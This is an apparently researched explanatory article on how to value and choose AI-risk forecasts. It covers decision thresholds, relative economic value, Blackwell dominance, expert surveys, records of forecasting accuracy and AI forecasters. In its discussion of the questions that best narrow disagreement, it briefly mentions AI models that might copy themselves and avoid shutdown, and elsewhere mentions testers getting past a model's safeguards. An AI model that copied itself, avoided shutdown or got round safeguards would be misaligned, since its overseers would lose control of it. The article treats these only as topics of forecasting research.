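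The agency's 5% threshold comes from the costs in the example and is unrelated to the 5% cutoff that scientists often use for statistical significance. Raiffa and Schlaifer complained that statisticians treated such cutoffs with "superstitious awe".

### Accuracy and value

The share of forecasts that turn out right is the most obvious measure of accuracy, but it doesn't show how much the forecasts add to the decision. The team is right about 16 of the dangerous models and 882 of the harmless ones, or 90% of the total. A rival who called every model safe without testing any would score higher, at 98%, but those forecasts would be worth nothing because the agency already releases every model by default.

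Even when two forecasters both add value, the more accurate one can add less. Suppose a timid team warns about only 20% of dangerous models and 1% of harmless ones. It is right 97% of the time, but its forecasts are worth $1.3 billion, less than a third of what the error-prone team's are worth. Counting correct forecasts treats a missed attack and an unnecessary delay as equally bad, but in this example a missed attack costs 19 times as much.

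Better scores exist, but they can give different results for the same forecasts. Richardson evaluated forecasts, issued five days ahead, of heavy rain (more than 20 millimetres in a day), which had a base rate of 2%, the same as the attack in the example. The forecasts scored 0.06 out of 1 on the Brier skill score, which compares the squared errors of the forecast probabilities with those from always quoting the base rate. They scored 0.65 on a measure of how well they separated occasions with heavy rain from the rest.

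Richardson attributes the gap to the different users each score implicitly represents. The Brier skill score equals the average benefit to users whose thresholds are spread evenly between 0 and 100%. Most of those users would never take precautions against something so rare, so they gain little from the forecasts. The other score is close to the benefit for the user whose threshold suits the forecasts best. People who want forecasts of a rare AI disaster usually have low thresholds, so a poor Brier skill score is weak evidence that such a forecast is useless.

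### The same forecast for different users

Meteorologists have a measure that puts the user's costs into the score. Richardson set it out in *Skill and relative economic value of the ECMWF Ensemble Prediction System* (1998), a memorandum for the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), and in a journal paper with the same title in 2000. Relative economic value is the saving from a forecast as a share of the saving from a perfect one:

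relative value = (loss on the base rate − loss with the forecast) ÷ (loss on the base rate − loss with a perfect forecast)

The 54% in the running example is a score of this kind. Richardson's version uses the threshold C ÷ L, but the formula also holds with C ÷ (e × L), because the damage a delay can't prevent is the same whatever the agency does, so it cancels out.

If the threshold is above the base rate, the formula simplifies to

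relative value = hit rate − false-alarm rate × (odds at the threshold ÷ odds at the base rate)

In the example this is 0.80 − 0.10 × 2.58, or 0.54. If the threshold is below the base rate, the agency's default is to delay, and the formula becomes

relative value = (1 − false-alarm rate) − (1 − hit rate) × (odds at the base rate ÷ odds at the threshold)

The next table keeps the same team and the same attack and changes only the cost of the delay.

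| Cost of the delay | Threshold | Choice without a forecast | Value of a perfect forecast | Value of the team's forecast | Relative value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 0.25% | Delay | $1.0 billion | 0 | 0% |
| $4 billion | 1% | Delay | $3.9 billion | $1.9 billion | 50% |
| $8 billion | 2% | Either | $7.8 billion | $5.5 billion | 70% |
| $20 billion | 5% | Release | $7.6 billion | $4.1 billion | 54% |
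| $40 billion | 10% | Release | $7.2 billion | $1.8 billion | 26% |
| $60 billion | 15% | Release | $6.8 billion | 0 | 0% |

The forecast's value peaks when the threshold equals the base rate of 2%. The agency is then indifferent between releasing and delaying, so even a modest shift in the probability is enough to decide between them. If a delay costs more than $8 billion, the agency releases models by default, and the forecast adds value by catching dangerous ones. Each false alarm costs more as the cost of a delay rises. If a delay costs less than $8 billion, the agency delays every model by default, and the forecast adds value by sparing harmless ones. As delays get cheaper, sparing those models saves less, but an attack that the team misses does just as much damage.

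The relative value peaks at the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate, which is 70% here. Forecasters call this difference the Peirce or Kuipers score. ECMWF explains that a perfect forecast scores 1 and a random or constant one scores 0, so the rival who calls every model safe scores 0 despite being right 98% of the time. The score is the most that any user could gain, however, and the agency with the $40 billion delay gains barely a third of it.

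The forecast has no value at either end of the table. The agency orders a $1 billion delay even after a reassuring report, because the remaining 0.45% risk is above its threshold of 0.25%. It doesn't order a $60 billion delay in either case, because even a 14% risk doesn't justify the cost. A yes-or-no forecast is valuable only to users whose thresholds lie between the two probabilities it can lead to, here 0.45% and 14%.

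Real forecasts also have limits of this kind. Richardson studied yes-or-no forecasts of at least light rain, made five days ahead, over the northern hemisphere in the winter of 2001–02. Users with thresholds around 30% got up to 40% of the benefit of a perfect forecast, while those with thresholds below 20% or above 60% got no benefit. When the forecasters gave probabilities instead, each user could apply their own threshold, and all users gained more than from the yes-or-no forecasts.

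An AI developer and a government agency may therefore agree on all the facts and still disagree about whether a forecast is useful. If the developer counts only its own lost sales and liability, its threshold could easily fall outside the range where the forecast is useful, while the agency's falls inside it.

### When one forecast is better for everyone

Suppose that a second team is more selective about issuing warnings. It warns about only 50% of dangerous models but also about only 2% of harmless ones. A warning from this team raises the probability of an attack to 34%, compared with 14% for the original team. If it gives no warning, the remaining risk is 1%, compared with the original team's 0.45%.

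For the agency whose delay costs $20 billion, the original team is worth $4.1 billion and the strict team $3.4 billion. If the delay costs $40 billion, the strict team is worth more, at $2.8 billion compared with $1.8 billion for the original team. Which team is better therefore depends on the costs.

One forecast can be at least as good as another for every user, regardless of how harmful false alarms and missed attacks are to them. *Comparison of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1951) gives a test for this. When there are two possible states, such as attack or no attack, and two possible reports, a forecast passes if its warnings raise the probability of attack at least as far as the other's do and the absence of a warning lowers it at least as far. A warning from the strict team raises the probability further, to 34% rather than 14%, but the absence of a warning from the original team lowers it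 further, to 0.45% rather than 1%, so neither team's forecast is better for all users.

Equivalently, the worse forecast is a garbled copy of the better one. *Notes on Blackwell Dominance* (Börgers, 2023) gives the proof. If a clerk passes on the original team's reports but reverses one in ten at random, the hit rate falls to 74% and the false-alarm rate rises to 18%. A warning then raises the probability only to 7.7%, and the absence of a warning lowers it only to 0.64%. No user could prefer the clerk's version, whatever their threshold. For the agency with the $20 billion delay, the reversals cut the value of the forecast from $4.1 billion to $2.1 billion.

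Garbling can also result from a choice about how to report a forecast. Suppose that both teams study the same evidence and that the strict team warns only when the original team does. They could issue a single report with three grades: a strong warning when both would warn, a weak warning when only the original team would, and no warning. After a weak warning, the chance of an attack is 7.1%. The agency with the $20 billion delay would act on either warning, and an agency with a $40 billion delay would act only on a strong one. Each would do as well as it would with the team it prefers. Either team's yes-or-no answer is a garbled version of the graded report, because it merges two of the three grades. This is another reason to publish probabilities, or at least grades, instead of yes-or-no verdicts.

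Blackwell (1953) notes in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* that when there are only two states, forecasts can also be compared by their two kinds of error, false alarms and misses. The better forecast has at least as high a hit rate as the other at any false-alarm rate a user will tolerate.

In practice, sources of information can sometimes be ranked the same way for all users. Blackwell's 1951 paper gives the example of an investigator who knows how common two characteristics are in a population and wants to find out whether they are independent or linked to a known degree. The investigator can sample from people with the first characteristic, people without it, people with the second, or people without the second. Sampling from the smallest of these four groups is the most informative, whatever decision depends on the answer.

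Such rankings are fragile, though. Blackwell gives an example with three possible states in which a tiny change to the numbers destroys any ranking. Harm from AI comes in many degrees, so few pairs of AI forecasters seem likely to have a ranking that holds for everyone. An agency choosing between two forecasters will usually have to work out the value of each for its own decision.

### When free information does harm

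In all of these calculations, the value of information is at least zero. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard reason: someone who receives a forecast can ignore it and do what they would have done anyway, so a free forecast can't hurt. The reasoning is sound, but it assumes a single decision-maker who updates correctly, acts on the right costs and can ignore the forecast.

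To update correctly, the agency has to know the team's hit rate and false-alarm rate, which it can only estimate from past cases. Even in weather forecasting, CAWCR, an Australian centre for weather and climate research, warns that users may get less than the calculated value if conditions change, if too few past forecasts were available to choose a threshold, or if the stated probabilities are biased. An agency that estimates a false-alarm rate from a handful of AI models has all three problems.

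People also make systematic mistakes when they combine forecasts. Suppose two teams each have a hit rate of 60% and a false-alarm rate of 30%. A warning from one team raises the probability of an attack to 3.9%, which is below the threshold, so either team's forecast is worth nothing alone. If the teams run separate tests with independent errors, warnings from both raise the probability to 7.5%, and the agency should delay. Having both forecasts is therefore worth about $1 billion.

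But suppose the second team ran no tests and only read the first team's report. Its warning adds no evidence, so the correct probability is still 3.9%. An agency that mistakes the two warnings for separate evidence will calculate 7.5% and delay. It would do this for 31% of all models and lose an average of $1.3 billion per model compared with ignoring both teams.

Amin and colleagues study this error, known as correlation neglect, in people who take advice from an AI system. In their model, advice does harm when the losses from using it badly exceed the value of what it adds to the person's own knowledge. If the person and the system rely on partly the same evidence, a weak system can make the person's decisions worse, while a much stronger one improves them. If the overlap is large enough, the person never benefits from the advice, and the best decisions come from either the person or the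 system alone. The paper also cites research in which AI predictions made radiologists' diagnoses less accurate under some conditions. Forecasters of AI risk often read the same papers and test results, so an agency that polls ten of them may get much less evidence than ten independent forecasts would provide.

Counting the full cost of a delay matters just as much, since an agency that omits part of it will set its threshold for acting too low and act on warnings it should ignore. When several developers or governments respond to the same forecast and to one another, the information can leave all of them worse off, as can happen in a race.

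Even a single official who does the sums correctly may not be free to ignore a forecast. If an attack follows a warning, the public will want to know why nobody acted on it, and the official will find it hard to answer that the false-alarm rate was too high. Forecasts from a team with an 80% hit rate and a 40% false-alarm rate would be worth nothing to an agency that can disregard them. But an official who feels obliged to delay after every warning would lose $1.8 billion per model on average, and would do better never to ask for the forecast.

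## Choosing which questions to forecast

The testing team in the running example answers exactly the question that matters to the agency, before the agency has to decide. Forecasters of AI risk can rarely do this, because the outcomes that worry people most may be decades away, so they look for earlier events that would change their estimates. Public forecasting platforms carry hundreds of questions about AI, but the popular ones tend to be those that people find interesting in themselves.

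In August 2024, the Forecasting Research Institute published *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg et al., 2024), which describes a method for finding better forecasting questions. The institute asked experts which events would most change their estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100.

### From an interview to a question

The researchers interviewed 21 experts on AI or existential risk and three superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of accurate forecasts. Each interview took about an hour. Interviewees first estimated the chance of extinction. They then named events that were at least 10% likely and would raise that estimate a lot, picked the best one for an early date, usually 2030, and repeated the exercise for later dates. The result is a conditional tree, a diagram of how the probability of extinction changes depending on whether each event happens.

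Staff turned these ideas into 75 questions precise enough for people to agree on the answer. For example, one expert worried that AI systems could deprive large numbers of people of control over their own lives. The answer to the resulting question is yes if, by 2030, AI systems in some country do at least one of several things, such as keeping 5% of voting-age citizens from voting in a national election.

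Eight skilled forecasters screened the 75 questions, spending about a minute on each. A fuller survey, at about 20 minutes per question, eventually covered thirteen questions plus ten popular AI questions from the platforms Metaculus and Manifold. For every question, the forecasters estimated the probability that the answer would be yes and the probability of extinction if it was.

### Measuring how much an answer would teach

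The study scores a question by how much its answer would change a forecaster's belief on average. Suppose the agency's analysts consider asking whether testers will get past the new model's safeguards within a day. They put the chance of a yes at 10%, and a yes would raise their estimated probability of an attack from 2% to 4.5%. Calculating the score takes four steps.

1. Work out the belief after a no. The two possible beliefs, weighted by their chances, must average 2%, so a no lowers the probability to about 1.7%.
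2. Measure how far each answer moves the belief. The study uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. With p for the probability before the answer and q for the probability after it:

   divergence = q × log₂(q ÷ p) + (1 − q) × log₂((1 − q) ÷ (1 − p))

This comes to 0.0170 bits for a yes and 0.0003 bits for a no. Weighting the two by their chances gives (0.1 × 0.0170) + (0.9 × 0.0003) = 0.0020 bits. The question's score is this average divided by the entropy of the starting belief, −p × log₂(p) − (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p), which measures how uncertain the analysts are. At p = 2%, the entropy is 0.141 bits, so the question scores about 1.4%.

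For a question whose answer would reveal for certain whether the attack will happen, step 3 would give the entropy itself. That is the maximum, so dividing by it makes the score a percentage of the maximum. Without the division, people who start out nearly certain would give every question a tiny score, because they have little uncertainty to remove.

Step 1 also limits how much a likely answer can change the forecast. If a yes had a 50% chance, it couldn't raise the probability of an attack above 4%, because the average would then exceed 2% even if a no ruled the attack out. The study's forecasters often broke this rule at first and had to revise their answers.

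### What the study found

The interview questions for 2030 scored nine times as high on average as the popular platform questions for the same period (p = .025). For later dates, they scored eleven times as high, but the evidence for a real difference was weaker (p = .10).

The top score, 6.34%, went to a question about a disaster by 2050. It resolves yes only if AI systems kill more than a million people without anyone intending it, and a panel of experts later concludes that the world's response has not noticeably reduced the risk of a repeat. The question about AI systems locking people out came second, with 3.55%.

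Even with a ninefold advantage, the interview questions for 2030 averaged only 1.2%, so the answer to a typical one would leave almost 99% of a forecaster's uncertainty in place.

The comparison also favors the interview questions. Most of the thirteen had passed a screening of all 75, in which the same eight forecasters took part, whereas the researchers chose the platform questions mainly for their popularity. Two of the thirteen were picked at random from the bottom half of the 75 and scored 0.26% and 0.02%, while the best two platform questions scored 0.28% and 0.27%. Much of the gain may come from scoring many candidates and keeping the best, which a platform could do with its own questions.

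Individual respondents had a large effect on the scores. One forecaster gave the lock-out event only a 0.5% chance but said it would raise the probability of extinction from 0.1% to 10%. That answer scored 25% of the maximum, and without it the question's average would drop from 3.55% to about 0.5%. The top question also ranked first because of one respondent's strong opinion. No two questions in the main survey had average scores that differed by a statistically significant amount, so the exact ranking means little.

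The forecasters also gave extinction a very low probability, 0.25% on average. Between that survey and a later one, two of them roughly quadrupled their estimates, one from 0.1% to 0.4% and the other from 1% to 4.2%, although none of the questions had resolved. On average, the group had predicted a rise that large for only two of the thirteen interview questions.

The one-minute answers affected only the screening, but they were unreliable. For the questions that forecasters answered again at greater length, the average probability of a yes rose from 19% to 28%. Five stand-ins who knew the concerned experts' views well did the screening on the experts' behalf. For the 2030 questions, the stand-ins' rankings ran opposite to the experts' own.

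The eleven experts in the survey put the chance of extinction at about 17% and found different questions informative than the superforecasters did. Their top question, at 14.7%, was whether the world will still lack a generally capable and demonstrably aligned AI system by 2070. The superforecasters gave it 0.37% and took a yes as mildly reassuring, perhaps because it could mean that nobody had built a generally capable one.

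The interview questions that the forecasters scored all have dates of 2030 or later, so nobody can yet fully check whether forecasters will change their minds as they predicted. The best questions are open to the public in Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024), a series that runs until 2100. The lock-out question also appears on Manifold as *Before 2030, will there be an AI-caused administrative disempowerment?*, where the probability was 34% after very little trading, compared with 16% from the study's superforecasters and 37% from its experts.

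### Questions that would narrow a disagreement

*Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk (FRI)* (Jhrosenberg, AvitalM and colleagues, 2024) summarises a sister study that the institute ran with 22 people in two camps. After eight weeks of reading and argument, the sceptical camp's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 0.12%, and the concerned camp's was 20%. The researchers wanted to know which answers would bring the two camps' estimates closer together, which requires another measure, the value of discrimination.

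McCaslin and colleagues measure the share of two people's disagreement that the answer to a yes-or-no question is expected to remove. They first calculate the divergence between the two people's current beliefs, counting it in both directions because nobody knows who is right. They then calculate the divergence between the beliefs the pair would hold after a yes, do the same for a no, and average the two results, weighting them by a compromise between the pair's estimates of the chance of a yes. The share is the expected fall in divergence divided by the initial divergence.

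A question can teach two people something and still increase their disagreement. Suppose one person puts a risk at 2% and another puts it at 20%. Both think a question has a 25% chance of resolving yes, and a yes would move their estimates to 6% and 50%. By this measure, they should expect to disagree 11% more after learning the answer.

The question that would most narrow the gap between participants was whether METR, a group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI can do things like copy itself and avoid shutdown. For the median pair of participants, learning the answer would narrow the gap from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5 on average, or about 5%. Jhrosenberg and colleagues had hoped for more, but they point out that if one question could settle a large disagreement, the two sides would probably disagree less already.

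### Using AI models to find questions

Interviews and careful question writing are expensive, and McCaslin's team suggested that language models might do some of the work. *CruxBench* (Dai, Piao and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 293 questions from Polymarket, a prediction market where people bet on events. For each question, a model wrote a smaller one that should resolve within a 30-day window. The researchers then used the same divergence to measure how far the market price moved when the answer to the smaller question came out.

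The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 0.016 bits, compared with 0.007 for a randomly chosen moment and 0.129 for the best moment in hindsight. More capable models generally did better, so newer models may well score higher.

Small differences in wording greatly affected a question's score. After thieves stole jewels from the Louvre, traders bet on whether any would come back by the end of the year. One model generated a question about whether police would identify or arrest a suspect, which scored 0.135 bits. Another generated a question about whether police would arrest and charge a suspect, which scored 0.002 bits because the charges came four days later, when the price already reflected most of the news.

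Models are also poor at predicting what their forecasts will depend on. *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (Reber, Reber et al., 2026) asked models to name in advance the sub-questions that would decide a forecast, then compared these with the points on which many separate forecasts of the same event disagreed. The two lists matched less often than they would have if shuffled at random. In one case, a model expected a Frontier Airlines bankruptcy to depend on the company's cash and borrowing capacity, but its forecasts differed over things like a bankruptcy-risk score. An agency that uses a model to find questions should therefore have it forecast the same event many times and check where the forecasts disagree.

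### Why an informative question can be worthless

The percentage of maximum measures how much someone learns. It also measures the value of information, but only for someone whose sole decision is which probability to announce and who earns a logarithmic score for accuracy. That person gains from any change in belief, but the agency can only release the model or delay it, so a change in belief has value to the agency only if the probability crosses the 5% threshold.

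The question about the safeguards scores about 1.4%, as does the study's fifth-ranked question, on whether extinction-level pathogens are becoming feasible. But the agency would release the model at either 4.5% or 1.7%, so the answer has no decision value.

Suppose the analysts instead ask whether police will uncover a group planning such an attack with an older model before the release date. They give this a 1% chance, and a yes would raise the probability of an attack to 10%. The question scores only 0.9%, but a yes would lead the agency to delay the release. The delay would prevent $40 billion of expected damage at a cost of $20 billion, so the question is worth 1% of the difference, or $200 million.

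The table compares these two questions with forecasts from the testing team, at two of its possible false-alarm rates.

| Source of information | Chance of a yes or a warning | Probability of attack after it | Probability of attack otherwise | Percentage of maximum | Decision value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question about safeguards | 10% | 4.5% | 1.7% | 1.4% | 0 |
| Question about police | 1% | 10% | 1.9% | 0.9% | $0.2 billion |
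| Testing team, 40% false alarms | 41% | 3.9% | 0.7% | 6.7% | 0 |
| Testing team, 10% false alarms | 11% | 14% | 0.45% | 27% | $4.1 billion |

With a 40% false-alarm rate, the team would outscore the superforecasters' top question and still be useless to the agency.

Common rules for writing questions can make this worse. The interviewers asked for events with at least a 10% chance, which would exclude the question about the police. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026) uses a prompt with a similar effect, telling AI question writers to produce sub-questions with "high entropy", whose answers are not almost certain in advance.

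To show what a score of 5% to 10% means, Jhrosenberg's team describes two typical cases. Depending on the answer to the question, a concerned participant who starts at 25% would move to 6.2% or 29.7%, and a sceptic who starts at 1% would move to 3.4% or 0.4%. If both would restrict AI only at 5% or above, the concerned participant would restrict it whatever the answer and the sceptic never would. The threshold for an existential catastrophe should be far lower than 5%, but that could make the answers even less useful. One member of the sceptical camp thought a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying called for the same policy as a 25% chance, so learning which figure is right wouldn't change the policy that person favours.

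The entropy-based score is still useful to a research institute that publishes for everyone, because the institute doesn't know its readers' thresholds and a question that is worthless to one reader may help another. For example, if the delay cost $10 billion, the threshold would be 2.5% and the question about safeguards would be worth $800 million.

Questions that are worthless alone can also be valuable together, like the warnings from two independent testing teams. McCaslin's team asked forecasters about all sixteen combinations of answers to four top questions. The forecasters' estimate of extinction risk would rise to 10.7 times its starting level if all four bad events happened, and fall to 0.3 times that level if none did.

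### A procedure for picking questions

An agency with a particular decision to make can start from the decision and work backwards.

1. Name the decision, the person who will make it and the last date on which they can. In the example, the agency must order the delay or allow the release by the planned release date.
2. Find the action threshold and the current probability. At 2%, with a threshold of 5%, the agency needs answers that could raise the probability. An agency that would delay by default needs answers that could lower it.
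3. Ask what someone would have to discover to cross the threshold. Drop any question whose alarming answer has more than a 40% chance, because an answer that likely can't raise the probability from 2% to 5%.
4. Check that the answer would arrive early enough to act on. The study's top question fails this test for most purposes, since a yes requires a million deaths. Word the question so that it resolves on the first solid evidence, as the question about an arrest did in the Louvre case.
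5. Ask forecasters for the chance of each answer and the probability of harm after it, and check that these average to the current probability. Then calculate the decision value, including that of promising combinations, and keep the questions that are worth more than they cost to answer.

If no answer that could arrive in time, alone or combined with others, would move the agency's estimate across the threshold, the agency should decide using what it already knows and spend the forecasting budget on a different decision.

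## Judging whether AI risk forecasts are accurate enough to act on

The agency in the running example starts from a 2% base rate and knows how often the testing team makes mistakes. Real agencies know neither number and have to rely on surveys of experts and a few years of scored forecasts on related questions. People disagree about whether such forecasts deserve any weight.

### What forecasters expect now

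The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is the most regular source of current estimates. It surveys computer scientists, economists, technologists and members of the public every month (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the results of the ninth wave, which ran from May 19 to June 10, 2026. Participants estimated the chance of AI directly causing a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of the world's population over five years or less. The median expert's answers depended heavily on how fast AI improves before 2030.

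| AI progress to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow: AI is a capable assistant to human workers | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid: AI matches or beats the best humans at mental and physical tasks | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The panel thought smaller disasters were much more likely. The median expert gave a 62% chance that AI will cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median superforecaster gave 70%, and the median member of the public 35%. Both experts and superforecasters thought that if such an event happened, there was an even chance it would come by 2035, which puts the experts' overall probability of one by then at roughly 31%. Most expected it to come from AI errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks.

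The median expert and superforecaster also gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU will restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. The US directive against Claude Fable 5 came two days after the survey closed, and it didn't count as such a restriction because the model was already public. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* covers a tenth wave, from June and July 2026, but that wave's questions were about AI's benefits, so the ninth wave's risk estimates are still the panel's latest.

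Another survey gives figures that look far more alarming. Researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland asked 272 experts about 24 risks. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) reports their estimate of a one-in-five chance that within five years AI will gain dangerous weapons capabilities or cause mass harm that could kill millions. LEAP's 1% forecast is for the deaths of some 800 million people by 2030, so the two surveys may not disagree.

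The agency can't use any of these numbers as its p, the probability of harm if nobody restricts the system, because none of them is about a particular model. Some LEAP participants also expected early disasters to lead governments to impose protective rules before a catastrophe could kill a tenth of humanity. Their estimates already include the effect of future restrictions, so they are too low for deciding whether to impose one.

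### How earlier forecasts turned out

The best evidence on accuracy comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022 with 169 experts and superforecasters. The median AI expert put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the middle half of the experts ranged from 0.25% to 12%. The median superforecaster said 0.38%, and three-quarters said 1% or less. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion, with incentives to share the best arguments, did not materially change either group's estimates.

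*AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (Harford, 2026) recounts how Philip Tetlock, one of the tournament's organisers, noticed in the 1980s that eminent analysts disagreed about how the cold war was going, and wondered what the word "expert" could mean if they did. He began collecting predictions and waiting for the outcomes. By 2025, the outcomes of 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* gives the scores.

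Both groups had badly underestimated AI. The table shows the probability that each assigned to what actually happened.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
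| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Neither group underestimated technology in general. Both expected hydrogen from renewable electricity to be far cheaper by 2024 than it was, and they expected machines to be removing at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines actually did.

Across all questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both easily beat a sample of educated members of the public. But individual forecasters did not beat two trivial rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, though it did not clearly beat the extended trend.

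The four AI results are less damning than they look because they aren't independent. Anyone who underestimated the general pace of progress would get all four wrong. Still, forecasters keep making the same mistake. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes an experiment Jacob Steinhardt ran from 2021 to 2023, in which superforecasters on the platform Hypermind underestimated benchmark progress by the widest margin. They still did so in the second year, after machine learning researchers had improved. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored a further 18 months of predictions and found that superforecasters had again expected progress to be too slow. AI experts did somewhat better, and company leaders were a little too optimistic. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* gives a newer example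 of the same error. In the summer of 2026, top forecasters saw only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of a handful of famous open questions in mathematics, during the year.

The tournament doesn't support trusting the experts' higher estimates of extinction over the lower ones. The correlation between participants' accuracy on the 38 questions and their views of the long-term risks was close to zero. Forecasting benchmark scores well may require different knowledge from judging whether an AI system would turn against people.

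### Forecasts of biological risk

Biological attacks are easier to study than extinction because researchers can test some of the steps. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts and 22 leading generalist forecasters estimated the chance that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028. The median expert estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists at troubleshooting laboratory experiments. Most participants expected AI to reach that level after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025.

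If those forecasts were consistent, o3's result should have raised the estimated risk about fivefold, from 0.3% to 1.5%, but a later survey suggests that it didn't. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists about a slightly broader range of outbreaks in 2028, and the median was again 0.3%. The comparison is loose because the surveys asked different people, but it suggests that forecasters who say "if this happens, the risk will be 1.5%" may not give that estimate when it does happen.

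The later survey's main purpose was to predict the results of a randomised trial by Active Site, a nonprofit. The trial gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete three core laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. Half could use the internet, and the other half could also use AI models from mid-2025, some with their biosecurity safeguards removed.

| Share completing all three tasks | Internet only | Internet and AI |
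|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters' median prediction | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists' median prediction | 30% | 40% |
| All forecasters' median prediction | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

This time forecasters had overestimated AI, and the people who knew the most about viruses made the least accurate forecasts. Only about five people in one group and four in the other succeeded, which is too few to rule out that AI gave some help, and newer models may help more. After learning the result, the median forecaster lowered the estimated risk of an outbreak from 0.3% to 0.2%.

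So forecasters have underestimated how soon AI would do well on tests, and have assumed too readily that novices can turn those abilities into laboratory work. A forecast of an attack depends on both steps, so an agency can't correct it by multiplying by a standard factor. The two errors could partly cancel, but if a new model gives much better practical help than its predecessors, they could stop cancelling without anyone noticing.

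Unlike most risk estimates, the biosecurity forecasts include an estimate of how effective preventive measures would be. The median expert put the annual risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. With safeguards on AI models and mandatory screening of DNA orders, that estimate fell to 0.4%, which implies the measures would prevent about 68% of the risk. The 68% is a guess, but an agency can use it as e in the threshold formula.

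### AI systems as forecasters

A team of superforecasters takes weeks and costs thousands of dollars, so an agency that could get equally good forecasts from software would ask many more questions. ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with superforecasters. The institute's earlier post, *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, extrapolated that AI would catch up in November 2026, but it caught up in July. The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were by then statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. In newer scores that Harford quotes, superforecasters have 68.9 points, the best AI system 68.8 and the general public 62.8.

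Contests with live human opponents support the same conclusion. AI systems took first, second and fifth place in a seasonal Metaculus tournament that ended in September, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) compared Metaculus' ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. The professionals' lead had fallen from about 20 points per question a year earlier to 0.26, far too little to be statistically significant.

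Good Judgment, a company that employs superforecasters, disputes the ForecastBench result in *Not So Fast*. It objects that the human scores date from 2024 and come from people working largely alone, whereas superforecasters normally work in teams and update often. The institute acknowledges that its comparison gets less reliable with time and has planned a new round. Good Judgment also points out that systems see the current market price for some questions, and that one older model's answers had a 0.994 correlation with those prices. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) checked all 527 entrants and found none that reliably beat the price it was shown. The superforecasters' median did not reliably beat the market price either, so the finding does not count against AI in particular. It still matters to an AI regulator, who will rarely have a well-traded market price to start from.

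The agency also needs a conditional forecast, a prediction of what will happen if it allows the release. Astral Codex Ten reports that when the institute tested AI systems about a year earlier, they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Even a good conditional forecast can mislead, because developers tend to release the models that passed their safety tests. "If they release it, an attack is unlikely" may therefore be true, but the agency can't use it to predict what would happen if it allowed the release of a model that had failed. Researchers at the institute are studying the problem with Freeciv, a strategy game, because they can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what difference it makes, which is impossible with a real model release.

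### The case against using the numbers

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic with past cases, a theory or a record of good forecasts, but that none of these can justify a probability of extinction from AI.

Insurers estimate a driver's risk from past accidents among a set of similar drivers, which statisticians call a reference class. Choosing a different set might change the estimate by 20%. For AI, people have proposed the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these shows whether anyone will build a superintelligent system or lose control of it.

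Theory works for forecasting asteroid risk because astronomers have counted thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to large ones, and data from nuclear tests help researchers estimate how big an impact would need to be to darken the sky and ruin harvests. The nearest equivalent for AI is to assume that a human-level system needs about as much computation as a brain. That assumption is much shakier, and it doesn't help predict whether people would keep control.

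This part of the argument seems right about extinction, but it is weaker for the kind of harm in the running example, because researchers can test the steps of a biological attack one at a time, as Active Site did. Forecasters did poorly there, though, so the tests should count for more than anyone's intuition about them.

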